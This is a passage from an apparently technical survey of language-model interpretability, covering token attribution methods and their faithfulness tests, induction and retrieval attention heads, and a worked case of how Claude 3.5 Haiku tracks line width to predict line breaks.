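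FlashTrace had the best deletion score on a task where it recovered less evidence than random guessing would. One possible reason is that the recovery test counts every word of a planted sentence, including words the model doesn't need. The deletion test counts any token whose removal disrupts the response, whether or not it is evidence.

The deletion test may also favour DeltaTrace, because the test replaces the source with end-of-sequence tokens and DeltaTrace's scores divide up the effect of that same replacement. The recovery test has no such link to the method, so it is better evidence that DeltaTrace finds the relevant text. On HotpotQA, where a method had to find every supporting fact, DeltaTrace succeeded on 85% of questions, compared with 75% for FlashTrace and 88% for AttnLRP.

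### Scores that ignore the target word

Liu and colleagues tested whether an attribution method needs the target word to find the text that supports it, using six models with 1 to 4 billion weights. They set the embeddings of the top-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how much the log probability of the correct next word fell. The test texts were German-to-English translations and passages from LAMBADA, whose final words are hard to guess without the wider context.

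The Fisher Scope, which scores influence on the whole predictive distribution, matched or beat all three target-specific methods in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the margins were small. On LAMBADA with Qwen2.5 3B, the Fisher Scope scored 1.41, compared with 1.39 for integrated gradients and 0.29 for random tokens (higher is better). The Temperature Scope scored 1.55 in that case, but on translation with Gemma 3 4B it scored 0.99, below the 1.20 for integrated gradients.

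The researchers conclude that the tokens that most influence the whole distribution also drive particular predictions within it. Another possible reason is that two of the target-specific methods explain the word's logit, while the test measures its probability. A word's logit can rise without making the word more likely if the other logits rise too.

One can look for influential text without knowing the correct next word. But a score that ignores that word can't show why a model preferred one word to another, such as "rock" to "concrete" in the bridge report.

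### Conditions for a faithful score

Faithfulness is how well attribution scores predict what happens when the text they point to is really changed. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, divide it into two conditions. The first is agreement:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta \ell$ is the actual change in a word's logit after an edit, $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change predicted from the scores, and $\xi$ is the largest acceptable error. If the predicted effect of masking a name is to lower a logit by 3.0 and it falls by 2.8, the error is 0.2, which is within a tolerance of $\xi = 0.5$.

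The other condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for that kind of edited input. Otherwise, the scores might correctly predict how the model reacts to strange text without being much help in understanding how it uses normal text.

### Small slopes can hide large effects

Gradient scores can fail the agreement condition because they measure the effect of a tiny change, while a deletion is a large one. The problem is worst for confident predictions. The slope of a word's log probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which is only 0.01 when the probability $p$ is 0.99. As Oh and Schuler point out, the gradient scores of all context tokens then shrink towards zero. Long documents are prone to this because predictions become near-certain more often as the context grows. The prediction of a repeated surname may depend entirely on one earlier mention, yet that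 mention can get a tiny gradient score.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add curvature, which measures how quickly the slope itself changes. For a change of size $h$, the estimate becomes

$$f(a + h) - f(a) \approx h f'(a) + \tfrac{1}{2} h^2 f''(a)$$

Including curvature can still leave a large error. In the earlier example of the curve $1/(1+e^{-a})$, it raises the predicted fall from 0.015 to 0.059, but the true fall is 0.498. The curve is so flat at $a = 6$ that its curvature is small too. In addition to using curvature, HETA masks each token and measures the change in the predictive distribution.

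Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA beats nine other methods, but one of their main results is hard to interpret. They joined an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer to a question, then subtracted the story's share of the attribution from the passage's share. The shares add up to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, but the paper reports HETA scores between 4.25 and 5.10.

Gradient scores are still often useful. In tests by Liu and colleagues, removing the tokens with the highest scores almost always hurt predictions far more than removing random tokens.

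### The choice of replacement can change the verdict

A deletion test measures the real effect of an edit, but the edited text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The result also depends on what, if anything, replaces the deleted words. Deleting "Valdrin" from the first sentence of the bridge report removes information, while replacing it with "Moreno" also introduces a rival answer.

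Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much this choice matters. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on four English classification tasks. Instead of removing the top-scoring words, they kept the top 20% and either deleted the others or replaced them with words from other examples. They then calculated how much of the prediction survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{original}) - s(\text{empty})}$$

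where $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and an empty review 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so retention is 79%. Filling the gaps with unrelated words lowers the score to 0.61 and retention to 39%.

Basu and Chakraborty repeated the calculation for 50 random sets of words of the same size and counted how often the top-scoring words did better. They treated a win rate above 55% as evidence of faithfulness. For scores based on attention weights, switching between deleting and replacing words reversed the verdict in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2's win rate on a task about whether one sentence follows from another was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on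 short texts, but replacement did for most models on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very odd text.

With deletion, the top-scoring words did worse than random words in 18 of 56 combinations, mostly for gradient scores. Some of these methods ranked words such as "a" at the start of a sentence above the words that expressed an opinion. The lowest of the 18 win rates was 29.5%, but several were very close to 50%, such as 49.4% and 49.6%, so not all of them show that a method was worse than chance.

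These tests asked models to classify inputs of at most 512 tokens. The replacement could have a larger or smaller effect when a model predicts the next word of a long document.

### Small scores add up in long texts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, planted a sentence with an invented password in up to 10,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked models for the password. They measured how much of the total attribution went to the instructions, the planted sentence and the question. With 1,000 tokens, the best existing method gave these parts about 20%. With 10,000 tokens, no existing method gave them more than 6%. The researchers' own method, which finds the tokens where extra attention would make the answer more likely, gave them about 15%.

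Relevant tokens can have a low share of the total score even when the ranking is right. In the 10,000-token test with Mistral 7B, about 72 tokens were relevant. If each of them scored ten times as high as each irrelevant token, the ranking would be perfect, but the relevant tokens would have only 7% of the total.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the rankings were better than the shares imply. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens from a set of questions about long texts. When they scored the tokens with AT2, an existing method, Qwen3 14B answered 82% of the questions correctly with a tenth of the tokens removed and 81% with half removed. When they removed half without using any scores, it answered 46% correctly. AT2 was less reliable at the very top of its ranking. With only 5% of the tokens left, accuracy fell to 36%, compared with 51% for the researchers'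 own method.

The planted-password test also assumes that the unrelated text has no influence, though that text may shift the probabilities slightly, for example by drawing attention away from the password. The test still shows that adding up scores over long passages is risky, because a whole irrelevant chapter could get more credit than the one sentence that contains the answer.

### Reasoning can take credit from its source

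Pan and colleagues found that a model's reasoning receives much of the attribution that would otherwise go to the prompt. Suppose a chatbot reads the bridge report, writes in its reasoning that pier 4 has loose stones, and then answers "Pier 4". Deleting the list item about pier 4 but keeping the reasoning will hardly change the answer, so the list item gets a low score. That score is correct for the last step, from reasoning to answer, but misleading about where the fact came from, because the model would probably have written different reasoning without the list item.

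Liang and colleagues reduced this problem in most of their tests by explaining the reasoning and the answer together, and FlashTrace's extra hops serve the same purpose.

### Models trained to handle missing text

The easiest of several ways to reduce the problem of unfamiliar input is to use at least two kinds of edit and compare both with random words, as Basu and Chakraborty recommend. In the task where Llama 3.2's two win rates differed by 44 percentage points, Qwen 2.5's were both about 77%, which is much stronger evidence that Qwen's scores were faithful.

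Another option, used by the F-Fidelity method, is to train the model further on altered text before testing it. But as with O'Connor and Andreas's retrained models, the results then describe the adapted model rather than the one people use.

Madsen and colleagues instead trained a model, Steerling-8B, to handle missing text from the start. They replaced a random share of the training tokens with a special mask token, and the model had to restore them. The model therefore learned to treat the mask as missing information, which makes the mask a natural baseline for attribution. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training.

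Steerling-8B was trained on masked input, but its input scores aren't always faithful. They come from integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline, a method that uses blends of mask and token embeddings that never appeared in training. Masking each token and rerunning the model would avoid the blends, but it would still miss evidence that is duplicated elsewhere in the input.

### Which property of a word mattered

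Even a perfectly faithful score doesn't show why a word affected the prediction. Suppose "river" in the bridge report gets a high score for the prediction of "scour", and masking it lowers the probability of "scour" by exactly the predicted amount. The model may have used "river" as evidence that the report is about flowing water, in which case "stream" would have worked just as well. Or it may have learned that the word "river" often appears near "scour". Oh and Schuler's results are ambiguous in a similar way, since many of the grammatically linked words with high scores were also strongly associated with the predicted words.

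Steerling-8B offers a partial answer because it also divides each logit among thousands of internal concepts, many with names that people can understand. This division might show that the concept "erosion" raised the logit of "scour". But it doesn't show which words in the text activated the concept, and the score for "river" doesn't show which properties of that word the model used.

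## Attention heads that retrieve repeated and related passages

A faithful attribution score can show that the first "Valdrin" in the bridge report affected the prediction of a later one, but not how the information reached the later position. Only attention heads move information between positions, so researchers look for the heads that make a prediction depend on distant text. They then disable those heads or change their output and see how the prediction changes.

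### The induction circuit

The best-understood case is the copying of repeated text. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues found it in 2021 in transformers with two layers and no feed-forward networks. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then looked for it in larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

In the context A B C A B, where each letter is a token, the next token is C if the pattern continues. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and records which token was there.

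| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |
| 5 | B | A |

The other head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At position 5, its query represents the current token, B, and its keys represent the recorded predecessors. The best match is position 3, where the recorded predecessor is B, so the head attends there and raises the logit of the token at that position, C. A one-layer model can't do this because the hidden state at position 3 contains nothing about the token before C until a head has acted.

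At the first "Valdrin" in the bridge report, a previous-token head can record that "Teresa" came before it. At the last "Teresa", an induction head can match this record and raise the logit of "Valdrin". The mention in section 2 doesn't match, because "Valdrin" follows a full stop there. If the tokenizer splits the surname into "Val", "dr" and "in", the circuit has to run again for each piece, and both earlier mentions match once the model has written "Val".

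The same rule works for any pair of tokens, even if they never occurred together in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only the repetition helps prediction. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit.

A common score measures only where the head attends. With a list of $N$ random tokens followed by an exact copy, the version in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) averages the attention that goes to the right places:

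$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=2}^{N} \alpha_{k+N-1,\,k}$$

Here $\alpha_{k+N-1,\,k}$ is the head's attention weight on position $k$ from the position $N-1$ places later. The token at that later position repeats the token just before $k$, so an induction head should attend to $k$. A head that always put all its attention there would score 1. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, found that the best head in each of eight small models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for chance.

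Copying can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel before and after induction heads formed during training. Afterward, the model was better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", a name that appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs".

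### Choosing between several earlier occurrences

Many tokens in a document are followed by different tokens in different places. In the bridge report, "the" comes before "bridge", "railings", "girders" and "piers", and a head that attended equally to all of them would help little in predicting the next word. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested whether induction heads can attend to the right successor.

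They built sequences from short chunks that contain the same random tokens in different orders. Suppose one chunk is b c a and another is c b a. The model reads one of each, then the start of a third:

b c a | c b a | b c …

The next token is `a`. The token `c` has occurred twice before, followed once by `a` and once by `b`, so a simple induction head would split its attention between the two. To predict `a`, the model has to use the fact that `b` came before `c` the first time but not the second.

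In the experiments, each 256-token sequence used four orderings of eight tokens. Each ordering appeared eight times, with the orderings arranged at random. A harder version used 512-token sequences in which chunks of four tokens also formed larger groups with a fixed internal order. The model had to recognise the group to predict the next chunk.

Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context alone. They had two types of induction head. Static heads, in earlier layers, attended to successors from any chunk. Adaptive heads, in later layers, increasingly favoured successors from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on. The adaptive heads' queries and keys could reflect more of the context as it grew, although their weights stayed the same.

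When the researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models did no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect, so the models needed their induction heads for this task. But the researchers removed static and adaptive heads together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the adaptive ones contributed.

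To find where the information about chunks comes from, Saanum and colleagues trained simple predictors, called probes, to tell from each head's output whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. For several heads, the probes were more than 90% accurate. Probes for the larger groups were less accurate, and the heads that carried this information were in later layers. The researchers call all of these heads "context matching heads".

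One context matching head in the 1.5-billion-weight model was a previous-token head. Such heads can carry context from more than one earlier token if they work in sequence. In the text "b c d", a head in one layer can record at c that b came before it, and a head in the next layer can then pass both b and c to d. Heads in later layers can add more tokens in the same way. Another context matching head attended directly to several preceding tokens.

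After the researchers removed that previous-token head, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its ability to choose those from the right chunk. The removed head must have supplied context from further back, while other heads presumably still supplied the previous token.

Removing all the heads whose probes were more than 85% accurate sharply reduced the accuracy of the predictions and made the induction heads attend to the wrong successors more often. Removing random heads did much less damage. The induction heads' errors help explain the fall in accuracy, because they show that these heads rely on the context matching heads to find the right successors. The main results also held in four other models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen families.

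Saanum and colleagues then tested prompts in ordinary English. In one prompt, someone visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, then visits San Francisco and sees the Golden Gate bridge. The prompt ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended about equally to both. The pattern held on average across 16 such prompts, each tested with its two options in both orders.

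This test measured where the heads attended, not which word the model predicted, and the researchers didn't remove any heads. The prompt also differs from the random sequences, where the context that identifies the right successor comes before it. Here, "Alamo" comes after "Antonio", so the hidden state at "Antonio" can't contain it. The choice must depend on the model's knowledge that the Alamo is in San Antonio, or on information that other heads gathered later in the prompt. Adaptive heads do favour the sensible word in ordinary text, but perhaps not through the same circuit as in the random sequences.

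### What removing a head can prove

Researchers can remove, or ablate, a head in several ways. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. This is simple, but later layers may never have received such an input during training, so some of the damage to predictions may come from the unfamiliar input, as with scrambled text. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many texts, which removes information specific to the current text but keeps the input to later layers closer to normal.

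Researchers can also leave a head in place and block only its attention to certain positions. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) applied this method to few-shot tasks, where the prompt contains a few solved examples. Stopping induction heads from attending to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token lowered performance about as much as removing the heads. The heads' contribution to these tasks therefore depended mostly on this attention pattern.

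If removing certain heads greatly reduces performance on a task and removing random heads changes little, that is good evidence that the model needs those heads for the task, but not that they perform it alone. Saldaña Ulloa removed the top induction head from each of the eight small models and, separately, the whole feed-forward block in the same layer. The table shows how much each removal worsened a copying score. The intact models scored between 11 and 18 points, so most of the effects are small. The last column compares the effect of removing the induction head with that of removing 24 random heads, in standard deviations.

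| Model | Head removed | Feed-forward block removed | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT 125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT 350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia 70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

Removing the feed-forward block did more damage than removing the induction head in five of the eight models. In those five, removing the induction head was not clearly worse than removing a typical random head. In the other three, it was clearly worse, and removing the feed-forward block did less damage than removing the induction head. In one of these three, Pythia 410M, removing the feed-forward block improved copying.

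The comparison is also uneven, because a feed-forward block is much larger than one attention head and the study has no baseline of random feed-forward blocks. The comparison gives good reason not to attribute copying to attention alone, but it is weak evidence that the feed-forward blocks do the copying.

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, have more specific evidence that feed-forward networks matter. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten labelled examples and asked it to label a new string as patterned, like "XHXH", or not. They looked for feed-forward neurons (single numbers inside the feed-forward networks) that become more active when a model starts repeating itself. When they set as many as 250 of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons to zero, choosing from the repetition neurons in the last fifth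 of the layers, the share of patterned strings the model recognised fell by as much as 60%.

The same study shows why removing one head at a time can mislead. Removing the top induction head had very little effect, but removing three or more reduced the share of recognised patterns by about 75 percentage points on the letter tasks. When several heads do similar work, each can look unimportant on its own, as can each copy of duplicated evidence in a document.

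Some of the drop may come from the model choosing "no pattern" more often, which would also explain why removing three heads made it better at labelling strings without a pattern. Removing more heads also led to broken output, and we can learn little about any specific ability from the model's wrong answers in that state.

Models can have redundant heads beyond those that researchers have identified. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better a model predicted 128 random tokens the second time it read them. Five known induction heads accounted for 61% of the improvement. Other heads contributed to the rest, though removing any one of them had almost no effect. The researchers found these heads by searching the model's weights for groups of heads that pass information to one another.

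Ablation gives the clearest evidence in models without feed-forward networks, because the heads' contributions essentially add up. In small models of this type, Olsson and colleagues found that almost all in-context learning, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, came from induction heads. In models with feed-forward networks, the heads' output also affects what those networks do, so Olsson and colleagues regard their ablation results there as only suggestive, and they had none for their largest models.

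### Copying words and copying meanings

A literal induction head copies one token at a time, which is not enough for translation because a word may have three tokens in one language and only one in another. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that the heads that copy whole words are mostly different from those that copy single tokens.

The main method was patching, which saves a head's output from one run of the model and inserts it into another. This tests whether the head's output is enough to change a prediction, whereas ablation tests whether the model needs the head.

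In one example, the tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". The first prompt contains some random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, then "w". In the second prompt, different random tokens replace the first half, so there is no "waxwing" to copy. The researchers took each head's output from the first prompt, at the last token before the final "w", and inserted it at the same place in the second. They then checked whether this increased the probability of "ax" after "w". A head that increases it must have passed on information about more than the next token, which was only "w".

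The test for heads that copy single tokens used random tokens instead of words and measured the effect on the next token. The top-scoring token-level heads overlapped little with the top-scoring concept-level heads. The two kinds also attended to different positions. When the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token-level heads attended to "window", the token they were about to copy, while concept-level heads attended to "ane", the first position where the hidden state can represent the whole word.

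Feucht and colleagues then removed each set of heads and gave the model a list of ten words to copy, translate or replace with synonyms or antonyms.

| Task in Llama 2 7B | Token-level heads removed | Concept-level heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Little change | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

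The first two rows are strong evidence for two separate mechanisms, because removing each set of heads damages a task that removing the other leaves almost intact. If one set were more important in general, removing it would hurt both tasks more. The last row shows that either set is enough to copy ordinary words. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, but the effect of removing token-level heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

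Without 32 of its token-level heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied exactly. For example, it changed "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "I have reread my comments on his lines".

Patching also works across languages. The researchers took the output of 80 concept-level heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted it into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". An earlier word can therefore cue its translation or a synonym, even if the predicted word appears nowhere in the context.

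Some heads copy both literal text and meaning. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the random-token test but also did more abstract matching. One attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another matched lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3" by category. The number in each line depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. The head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category, even if they shared no words with the current line. Feucht and colleagues also found some heads that attended both to the next token and to the end of the next word.

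### Scoring what a head adds

Attention heads that find information in a long text are called retrieval heads. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026), the first method for finding them, by Wu and colleagues in 2024, relied on literal copying. Wu and colleagues took a long text and inserted a sentence containing the answer to a question. A head got credit if the token it attended to most was in the inserted sentence and matched the token the model wrote.

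This misses heads that attend to one word and promote another. In an example from Gema and colleagues, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and raises the logit of "Yuki", the person connected with it. If "Yuki" comes before "Eiffel Tower" in the sentence, an earlier layer may already have copied the name to the position of "Tower".

Their method, LOCOS, measures how much a head adds to the logit of the correct answer $y$ from each position $j$ in the context:

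$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \,(v_j W^O) \cdot u_y$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $v_j W^O$ is what the head would add if it attended only to that position, and $u_y$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer. In another example from the paper, one head has an attention weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing to the logit of "Yuki". Another has a weight of 0.08 but contributes 1.3, so a method based on attention weights would pick the wrong head.

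LOCOS then compares the planted sentence with the rest of the text. If the sentence has $n$ tokens and the whole context has $N$, the score is

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{planted}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{planted}} \phi_j$$

Suppose the planted sentence has 20 tokens and contributes 1.5 in total, while the other 2,000 tokens contribute 30. Multiplying 30 by 20/2,000 gives 0.3, the amount 20 average tokens would contribute, so the score is 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. A head that raised the logit of "Yuki" equally from every position would score zero. The final score is an average over the answer tokens in trials the model got mostly right.

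Gema and colleagues tested LOCOS on NoLiMa, a set of questions that share few or no words with the sentence containing the answer. The texts were 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. To disable a head, the researchers replaced its query with an average query, so that its attention no longer depended on the current token. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct answer.

| 50 heads disabled in Qwen3 8B | NoLiMa score |
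|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads | Close to 0.4 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, applied to NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, applied to literal retrieval | 0.292 |
| Attention to the planted sentence compared with the rest | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

About half of the improvement over the best earlier result in the table comes from comparing the planted sentence with the rest of the text, and the rest comes from measuring what the head adds instead of where it attends. This split varies by model. LOCOS also did clearly better than the attention-only version in Qwen3 32B, but the two were about equal in Qwen3 14B and OLMo 3.1 32B. In Gemma 3 27B, the attention-only version found heads whose removal did more damage.

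Because LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, removing them might lower the score even if they had nothing to do with retrieval. In a control test, removing heads that raised this logit mainly from text outside the planted sentence lowered the score no more than removing random heads did.

After the same removal, the model could still recall facts from its weights, such as which country Paris belongs to, and do simple arithmetic about as well as before. This suggests that it didn't score exactly zero because it had lost the ability to write sensible text. These questions are short, though, so the model may still have had a more general difficulty with long inputs. Removing the heads also hurt literal retrieval in five of the six models tested, though less than retrieval by meaning. The 50 heads are therefore best seen as retrieval heads in general, including some that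 the earlier method misses.

Performance also fell on other tasks with long texts. In Qwen3 8B, accuracy dropped from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on a version of BABILong that involves tracking objects as they move. The results were less consistent in other model families. On MuSiQue, removing the heads found by literal retrieval lowered accuracy more in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

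LOCOS measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, not its effect through later layers. When the researchers used patching to rank the heads by their full effect, only two of the top ten in Qwen3 8B, and three in Gemma 3 12B, were also in LOCOS's top ten. LOCOS is evidently good at finding a group of heads that retrieval depends on, but not at ranking them by importance.

### Heads that encode the task

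Translating a word from a list requires knowing which word comes next and which language to use. Feucht and colleagues found that different heads supply these two pieces of information. Function vector heads encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. When the researchers inserted the output of these heads from a French-to-English translation prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. Patching the concept-level heads had changed the word but not the language.

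Yin and Steinhardt argued in 2025 that function vector heads, not induction heads, are mainly responsible for few-shot learning. This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that disabling 1% of induction heads substantially reduced few-shot learning. Overlap between the two groups could explain some of the disagreement, since removing heads that belong to both would make either group look important.

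The result also depends on how one measures in-context learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) removed both types of head from three models: a standard model, one that gained layers during training, and one that reuses some of its layers. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads had the larger effect on how much loss improves between early and late tokens, reducing that improvement more, which is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's observations.

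The loss measure is more relevant to long documents, most of which contain no solved examples of a task. After the first few tokens, removing function vector heads hurt predictions more than removing induction heads, but the effect of removing function vector heads soon levelled off. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became larger in the two modified models. One plausible reason is that a text's language and type are usually clear early on, while each further page adds names and phrases that may come up again. For example, a 50-page bridge report is only slightly easier to recognize as a bridge report than a one-page version, but it contains far more text for an induction head to match.

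## A worked case: how a model infers the line width of a document

An induction head needs an earlier token to match, but the line break after "winter and to" in the bridge report depends on the 60-character line width. A model can infer that width only from where earlier lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this kind of prediction.

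The researchers removed the line breaks from a variety of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Claude predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line. Wrapped text is common in source code, email archives and court rulings, so the model had probably seen plenty of it in training.

Claude has to combine the line width, the number of characters already on the line, and the length of the next word. In the bridge report, the current line has 54 characters, and "repeat" needs 7 more, including its space, so the line has to break. "Check" would need only 6, so the line could continue.

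### Attribution graphs

The study began with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps inside a model that led to one prediction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. A model's internal activity is hard to interpret directly, so researchers train another network to break it into features, patterns that become active in particular circumstances. For example, one feature in Claude is active when the current line has about 35 to 55 characters.

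The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. Each edge shows how much one node directly raised or lowered another. The method replaces the model's feed-forward networks with a more interpretable approximation. Graphs made with the software library *circuit-tracer* include error nodes for what the approximation misses. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added information about why attention heads attend where they do.

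Gurnee and colleagues graphed how a model's features affected one another on a text wrapped at 50 characters. The last line had 42 characters, which left 8 for the next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, but it needed 10 including the space before it. Features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activated features for the distance to the end of the line. Those features and one for the word "aluminum" then activated a feature that raised the probability of a line break and lowered that of "aluminum".

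A graph like this is only a hypothesis, because it covers one prompt and relies on an approximation of the model. But it showed the researchers what to look for. Before that, they had made little progress using only probes and patching. Some of their probes were for quantities that Claude doesn't represent separately, such as a mixture of the line width and the current position. They also hadn't expected the model to store the width only at the line breaks.

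### Counting characters and measuring earlier lines

A model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to learn how long each token is. Claude's embeddings encode these lengths, and attention heads in the first two layers add them up.

Five attention heads in the first layer produce much of the model's estimate of how many characters the current line contains. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the previous line break, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The heads make this switch at different points, so their combined output indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far. In effect, they multiply this number by the average token length, about 4 characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The unfinished line in the bridge report has 11 words. If each is one token, the first estimate would be 44 characters, and the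 correction would have to add another 10.

Heads in the second layer refine the estimate. The R² between the estimated and true counts (1 is a perfect fit) was 0.93 for the five first-layer heads and 0.97 for 11 heads across both layers. Gurnee and colleagues left out the feed-forward networks at this step because attention heads affected the count four times as much.

Claude seems to measure the width in a similar way. At each line break, a partly different set of heads counts the characters since the previous break, and the model stores the count at that line break.

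The word after each line break also helps narrow down the width. The line ending in "county" has 60 characters, so the width is at least 60. The next word, "to", would have needed 3 more characters, so the width is at most 62. "Repeat" would fit on the current line if the width were 61 or 62, but all four full lines have exactly 60 characters, which makes 60 much more likely.

Gurnee and colleagues didn't test how well Claude uses this kind of evidence. They also don't know how Claude combines earlier lines of different lengths. It might use the longest line so far, or an average weighted toward recent lines.

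### Why the counts lie on a curve

The researchers averaged Claude's hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150, which gave 150 points. Joined in order, the points form a twisting curve, somewhat like a coiled spring. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the points.

The curve lets an attention head compare the count with the width. An attention score is a dot product, so if the count and the width were single numbers, the score would be their product, which would not measure how close the line is to its end. With a count of 54, a width of 60 would give a score of 3,240 and a width of 80 would give 4,320, even though the end of the line is further away in the second case.

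A circle solves this problem. Suppose each character corresponds to 2 degrees, so that a count of 54 is at 108° and a width of 60 is at 120°. The dot product of two points on a circle of radius 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. If a head first rotates the counts forward by 6 characters, its score for a width $w$ and a count $c$ is

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(2^\circ \times (w - c - 6)\big)$$

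The score reaches its maximum of 1 when 6 characters remain, whether the width is 60 or 80. When the width is 60 and the count is 20, the score is cos 68°, or 0.37.

Claude has heads that work much like this, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. In the hidden states, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the similarity rises to almost 1 for counts slightly below the width, so the head attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

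A curve also helps keep neighbouring counts apart. On a straight line, 150 counts would have to be very close together or spread over a huge range of sizes, and transformers rescale their hidden states in a way that removes much of the difference in size. Points on a curve can have similar sizes but different directions. Additional dimensions leave room for more bends, which separate neighbouring counts better but make some distant counts slightly similar again. The softmax in the attention step largely suppresses this effect.

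One boundary head isn't enough to estimate accurately how many characters are left in the line. One head's output was similar with 5 and with 17 characters left. Claude adds the outputs of several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the end of the line, and the sum distinguishes all the distances that matter.

### Will the next word fit?

Near the end of the network, Claude represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can therefore separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In the bridge report, with 6 characters left, a word that needs 7 would be on one side of the boundary and a word that needs 6 would be on the other.

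Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text. Given a random position that needed a line break and another that didn't, the boundary ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors came from Claude's guess at the next word, which it has to make before writing the word, as it does when it plans a rhyme.

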